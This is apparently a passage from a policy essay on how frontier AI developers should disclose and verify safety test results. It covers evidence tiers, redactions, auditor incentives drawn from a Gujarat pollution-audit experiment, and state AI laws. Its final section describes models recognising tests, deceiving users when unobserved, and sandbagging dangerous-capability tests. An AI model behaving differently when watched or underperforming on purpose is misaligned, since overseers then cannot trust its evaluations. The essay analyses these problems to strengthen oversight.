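Publishing everything about a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues deal with this by dividing evidence into three tiers, which allow claims of different strength:

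| Tier | When it applies | Who sees what | What the author may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not add much risk | Everyone gets what they need to repeat the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication is risky but experts can review the evidence in confidence | Independent reviewers see everything; the public sees a summary, the reasons for redactions and the reviewers' statement | A strong conclusion with qualifications |
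| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The public sees the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not that the model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

Under the last rule, called right-scaling, developers may keep their evidence secret, but they may not then base strong claims on it. This gives a developer that wants to call its model safe a reason to let someone check its evidence. The rule does nothing about a developer that is happy to stay silent, so it must supplement a duty to publish results, not replace it.

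Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented model that stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 prompts. The reviewers find this claim adequately supported within its scope, but they note that the automated grader disagreed with people on about 8% of a sample. At that rate, it would have misjudged about 190 of the 2,400 responses. The model also had no agent tools, and nobody checked whether it recognised the test. These are large gaps, since a real attacker could give the model tools. Readers who see only "adequately supported" would be too reassured, so the law should require the claim itself to state its main limits, such as "without tools, the model stayed below our threshold."

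An author might also put evidence in a more secret tier than it needs. Under the proposal, reviewers can reject that choice, and authors who refuse to move the evidence must weaken their claim. A government could go further and nearly abolish the restricted tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues reserve that tier for material a conference cannot handle safely, such as working tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, but governments already employ people with security clearances to study such material.

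Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that confidential review would take 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among five to seven reviewers, and would start with at most five papers per conference. If each restricted claim in a system card took as long, a card with ten of them would need 400 to 600 hours. A regulator could therefore review only the claims that matter most to a release and a random sample of the rest.

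### What may developers redact?

Hazardous detail is the best reason to redact, but it seldom justifies hiding a whole test. STREAM gives an example question about modifying a dangerous pathogen, with the pathogen, genes and laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see that the task requires a long, detailed protocol and how hard it is compared with the rest of the test. Anthropic could have done the same for a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in its Claude Opus 4 report. Because it gave no example, reviewers comparing the three reports could not tell whether the questions tested planning or recall.

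Publishing scores can occasionally be hazardous too. Attackers who learn that a determined attempt raised a model's success from 3% to 55% will know that the attempt is worth making. Researchers who find a security flaw in software commonly tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. A disclosure law could likewise let a developer delay publishing the third row of the table for, say, 90 days while it repairs its safeguards. The regulator would see the result immediately, and the developer could not advertise the 3% in the meantime.

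Bowen and colleagues would let developers disclose less to the public when security is at stake. At a minimum, the public would learn whether a model had crossed certain thresholds. Government institutes would receive the full methods and results and write a public summary. This would protect the details, but the public wouldn't learn how close the model came to a threshold. Publishing scores in broad bands, such as 40–60%, would reveal more without giving attackers useful instructions.

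Trade secrets justify fewer redactions. A developer may have valuable software for getting the best performance out of its model, and competitors could copy it from a full description. But readers only need to know how hard the developer tried to get that performance. The developer can disclose that the model had a command line, 50 attempts and two hours for each task without publishing the software. The law should not let developers treat scores, the number of tasks or thresholds as trade secrets.

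Developers should state the reason for each redaction and the kind of information removed, as SB 53 already requires where possible. The law should also adopt STREAM's condition that an independent party receives any hazardous details and contributes a statement to the report, so that someone other than the developer knows what is missing.

### When should a report change?

Test results go out of date even if the model stays the same. Outsiders may find better ways to use its abilities or a way around its safeguards, and researchers may discover errors in the test. A developer should then correct its report within a fixed time, keep the old version public and list what changed, as Zhu proposes for safety frameworks.

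Waiting for such events before requiring a new test is risky, because a developer may prefer not to look for them. A yearly review would catch some problems but could come months too late. STREAM suggests a way to set better deadlines by asking developers to predict how capable their models will be in the near future. If a developer expects better tools to push its model over a danger threshold within four months, the law could require a new test after three. Developers might predict too little progress to avoid extra testing, so the regulator would need to compare each prediction with what happened.

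Open-weight models need a different rule. Their developers cannot update copies that people have already downloaded, and others may have made those copies more capable or removed their safeguards. The original developer can still warn users about a newly discovered danger. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that would record which earlier models each model was built from, so that people could trace a warning about one model to those derived from it.

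Reporting templates also become outdated. A statute that required scores on the easier virology test would have forced developers to keep publishing a number that no longer distinguished a stronger model from a weaker one. Legislators could avoid this by writing only the lasting requirements into the statute, such as the model version, results with and without safeguards, the number of attempts and the threshold. An agency could set the tests and revise them every year. When a test changes, developers should report results on both the old and new versions for one model, so that readers can tell whether a lower score reflects a safer model or a harder test.

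## Who can check that disclosed results are true?

A report can contain everything a disclosure law requires and still mislead. Suppose a developer writes, "The model solved 4 of 50 hacking tasks, so it would be little use to a serious attacker." This could be wrong for three reasons. The test records may show 14 solved tasks. The developer may have counted correctly but given the model a faulty command line, so that it could not have solved most of the tasks. Or the test may have been run properly but not support the conclusion, because the tasks were much harder than those attackers usually need help with.

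Catching each error takes different access:

| Question | What the checker needs | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer report what it found? | The original test logs, a full list of tests and staff to question | A bad test that the developer reported faithfully |
| Did it run the test properly? | The exact model version, with and without safeguards, and the prompts, tools and grading instructions | Other tests that the developer left out |
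| Does the result support the claim? | A detailed report, expertise in the danger and sometimes records of real use | False figures in the report |

An auditor can compare a report with the logs without access to the model, much as an accountant compares a company's accounts with its invoices. Checking how the developer ran a test usually means repeating part of it, and outsiders can rarely do that on a model with its safeguards removed. If the published report is detailed enough, outside experts can often use it alone to judge whether a result supports a claim. Readers therefore learn little from an auditor's approval unless they know which of these checks the auditor made.

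### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Access is of little use to a checker who has a reason not to report bad news. The best experiment on this problem is reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had since 1996 required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit with measurements of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. This happened despite safeguards that were strong on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than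 three years in a row.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half of them, chosen at random, got a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
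- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' readings showed that only 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

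The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported fewer readings as within the limit where the new rules applied, so the drop was not only due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings typically vary). The worst polluters accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it took its harshest measures, such as closure notices and cutting off electricity, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings.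 Capping the highest readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Some would probably fail alone. For example, higher pay would do little if plants could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

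### What would work for AI

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few large developers and few people qualified to check them. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work of this kind.

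The shortage of experts also creates conflicts of interest. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, and the careers of the report's contributors show how small the field is. Since working on the report, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives developers' incident reports. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, even though such moves are not improper.

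Re-checks would be especially valuable, but they need a different design. Two teams that attack the same safeguards may get very different results because one has a better idea, whereas two engineers who sample the same outlet should get similar readings. If auditors' pay depended on agreement with the re-check, a team that found a new way past the safeguards would lose money whenever the re-checkers missed it. A regulator could tie pay to accuracy only for work with a right answer, such as counting results in the logs or repeating a fixed set of tasks. For open-ended attacks, it could pay a bonus for each weakness that someone else can reproduce.

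Re-checking a fifth of the audits would also achieve little if there were only eight a year. The regulator would do better to re-check a fifth of the results in every audit. Suppose an auditor approves 50 results, of which five are false, and the regulator re-checks ten at random. The regulator has about a 69% chance of finding at least one false result. An auditor that expected to lose its licence if caught would be taking a serious risk by approving false results.

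The effect on pollution is less likely to carry over to AI. In Gujarat, an honest pollution reading could lead the regulator to shut a plant. California's and Illinois's AI laws set no limit on how dangerous a released model may be, so an accurate audit leads to a penalty only if it shows that the developer broke its own safety framework or another of its duties.

### Illinois requires an audit

California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before they passed it. Illinois has since adopted one in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. SB 315 is the only one of the three state frontier AI laws to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year.

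Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. But a developer can replace a strict auditor the next year, and the act does not provide for re-checks. It also sets no limit on how long a developer can keep a friendly auditor, and its penalties apply to developers, not to auditors who approve false claims. Gujarat's old system failed even though it had rules on both auditor tenure and penalties for auditors.

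A concentrated audit market may help, since a well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this effect but point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight. Illinois could copy Gujarat's central pool fairly easily. The act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, and legislators could add auditors' fees to those costs.

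The auditor is allowed to see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't specifically give the auditor a right to run the model. An auditor is therefore well placed to check whether the developer reported its results accurately, but may struggle to check whether the developer ran the tests properly.

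The audit covers all the duties in the same section of the act, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could object to a claim that goes further than the evidence. But much of the work will probably be comparing the developer's conduct with its framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as a way to confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A developer with vague standards will find it easier to pass.

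The auditor must describe its methods, any material departures from the act's requirements and its own conflicts of interest. But the developer publishes the summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, within 30 days of receiving the report. It may make the same kinds of redactions as under SB 53. Apparently it may do so even in the copy it gives state officials, although another clause assumes that officials will sometimes have a full version. If officials see only the redacted copy, nobody outside the company and the audit firm can tell whether the redactions hide a bad result.

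The law firm Cooley (2026) argues that the act goes from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. It compares the audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, where large online platforms also pay for their own audits. The act does make this change, but how reliable the audits are will depend on how willing auditors are to report problems when they could lose a client by doing so.

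### California approves auditors without requiring audits

Governor Newsom signed two bills about AI auditing on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither bill requires a developer to commission an audit.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of the bill before it became law, describes one audit that verifies that a model complies with state law and another that assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". The second audit could be more informative than the Illinois audit if the standard required auditors to repeat tests, because a developer could not pass by writing an undemanding framework.

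The register addresses auditors' incentives more directly. The public would be able to report misconduct by auditors, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which estimated the state's cost at $5 million to $10 million a year. The bill also restricted audits of companies that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months, and barred auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers on their own staff, according to LegiList's *AB 1405*. Public complaints are a weak substitute for random re-checks, however, because outsiders seldom see enough of an audit to know it was bad.

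The two laws will be more useful if California later requires audits, since the state will already have a list of approved auditors. Congress could require third-party audits first through the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would also override new state requirements on the subject, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported on 10 September that the bill had not advanced.

### Voluntary promises

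In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could have better access than any auditor under the Illinois act. Someone present during a test can see whether the tools worked, which runs the staff discarded and whether anyone changed the threshold afterwards.

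The evaluators' independence will depend on the agreements they sign. Even if a foundation pays their salaries, they have much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors if the company can end the agreement at any time. A stronger agreement would run for a fixed period and give the evaluators the right to publish a statement that the company could edit only to remove hazardous details.

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September also provides for an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose a lenient auditor or kept the findings secret might be criticized, but nobody could sue it under the accord.

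| Arrangement | Who selects and pays the checker | What the checker sees | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report, which the developer publishes |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state approves or registers auditors but requires no audits | Depends on the law or contract behind each audit | Depends on the law or contract behind each audit |
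| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No legal rule: depends on each agreement | Potentially tests as they happen | No legal duty to publish |
| White House accord | No legal rule | No legal right of access | No legal duty to publish |

### Employees who know what is missing

An auditor who asks for every test record sees only those the developer kept and hands over, but an engineer who ran the tests may remember one whose record is missing. Whistleblowers are therefore the best check on selective disclosure, particularly when outsiders don't know that a test took place.

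Illinois bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. They can report to the attorney general, the state's emergency management agency, federal authorities or a manager. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk breach the act, so an employee can report one without showing that anyone is in danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

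These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Others must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The definition does not mention contractors, although developers often use outside testers. The act also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, and anonymity offers little protection when only four people worked on a test. Covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This matters because someone who has just lost a job may be unable to pay for a lawsuit. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

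### Government testers

Government institutes can repeat tests themselves, and they don't depend on fees from the developers whose results they check. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

Voluntary access creates a subtler version of the conflict in Gujarat. A developer doesn't pay the government institute that tests its models, but it can stop cooperating. An institute that published harsh findings might receive the next model later, or only with the model's safeguards on. A legal right of access removes this pressure. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models so that it can evaluate them itself.

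Government tests, however good, also cannot help readers of a system card judge the developer's claims if the results stay secret. President Trump's administration promised a voluntary assessment scheme in an executive order in June 2026, and MLex reports that critics object to the scheme keeping the details private. An institute could help, without revealing anything hazardous, by stating whether its own results agreed with the developer's published ones.

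### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model may also behave differently when tested, even if no one intended it to, because it has learned in training what tests look like. A developer can then run an established test correctly, report the result accurately and still make a false claim about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

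Suppose a model deceives users in 10% of real situations where deception would help it finish a task. When tested in such situations, it recognises 80% of the tests and never deceives anyone in those. It treats the other 20% as real, so testers will find deception in 20% × 10% = 2% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 10%. An auditor who compared the report with the logs would find nothing wrong, and one who repeated the test would get the same result.

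A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, if it recognises the test. Researchers call this sandbagging. The developer would then report a score well below the model's real ability.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models distinguished tests from real conversations far better than chance, though not as well as people did. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in roughly one in eight conversations with an automated tester, the model said it might be in a test. Both results concern older models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that the problem was growing.

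Counting such remarks gives only a rough idea of the problem, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A developer could also train its model to stop making the remarks. The published figure would fall, but the model might be just as good at recognising tests.

Evaluators have better methods, but these require more access. They can build tests from real conversations, with personal details removed, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also look for signals inside the model that it recognizes a test, and suppress them. When Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved more often in some tests. Outsiders cannot repeat that experiment without access to the model's internal workings, which developers of closed models rarely grant.

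A disclosure law could require developers to report how often a model showed signs of recognising a test, how they looked for those signs and whether results differed between realistic and obviously artificial tests. Developers should also compare their test results with what they observe in real use. In the example, if monitoring found deception in 10% of real cases, the 2% figure could not support a claim about ordinary behaviour. But developers would get that evidence only after release, when people were already relying on the model.
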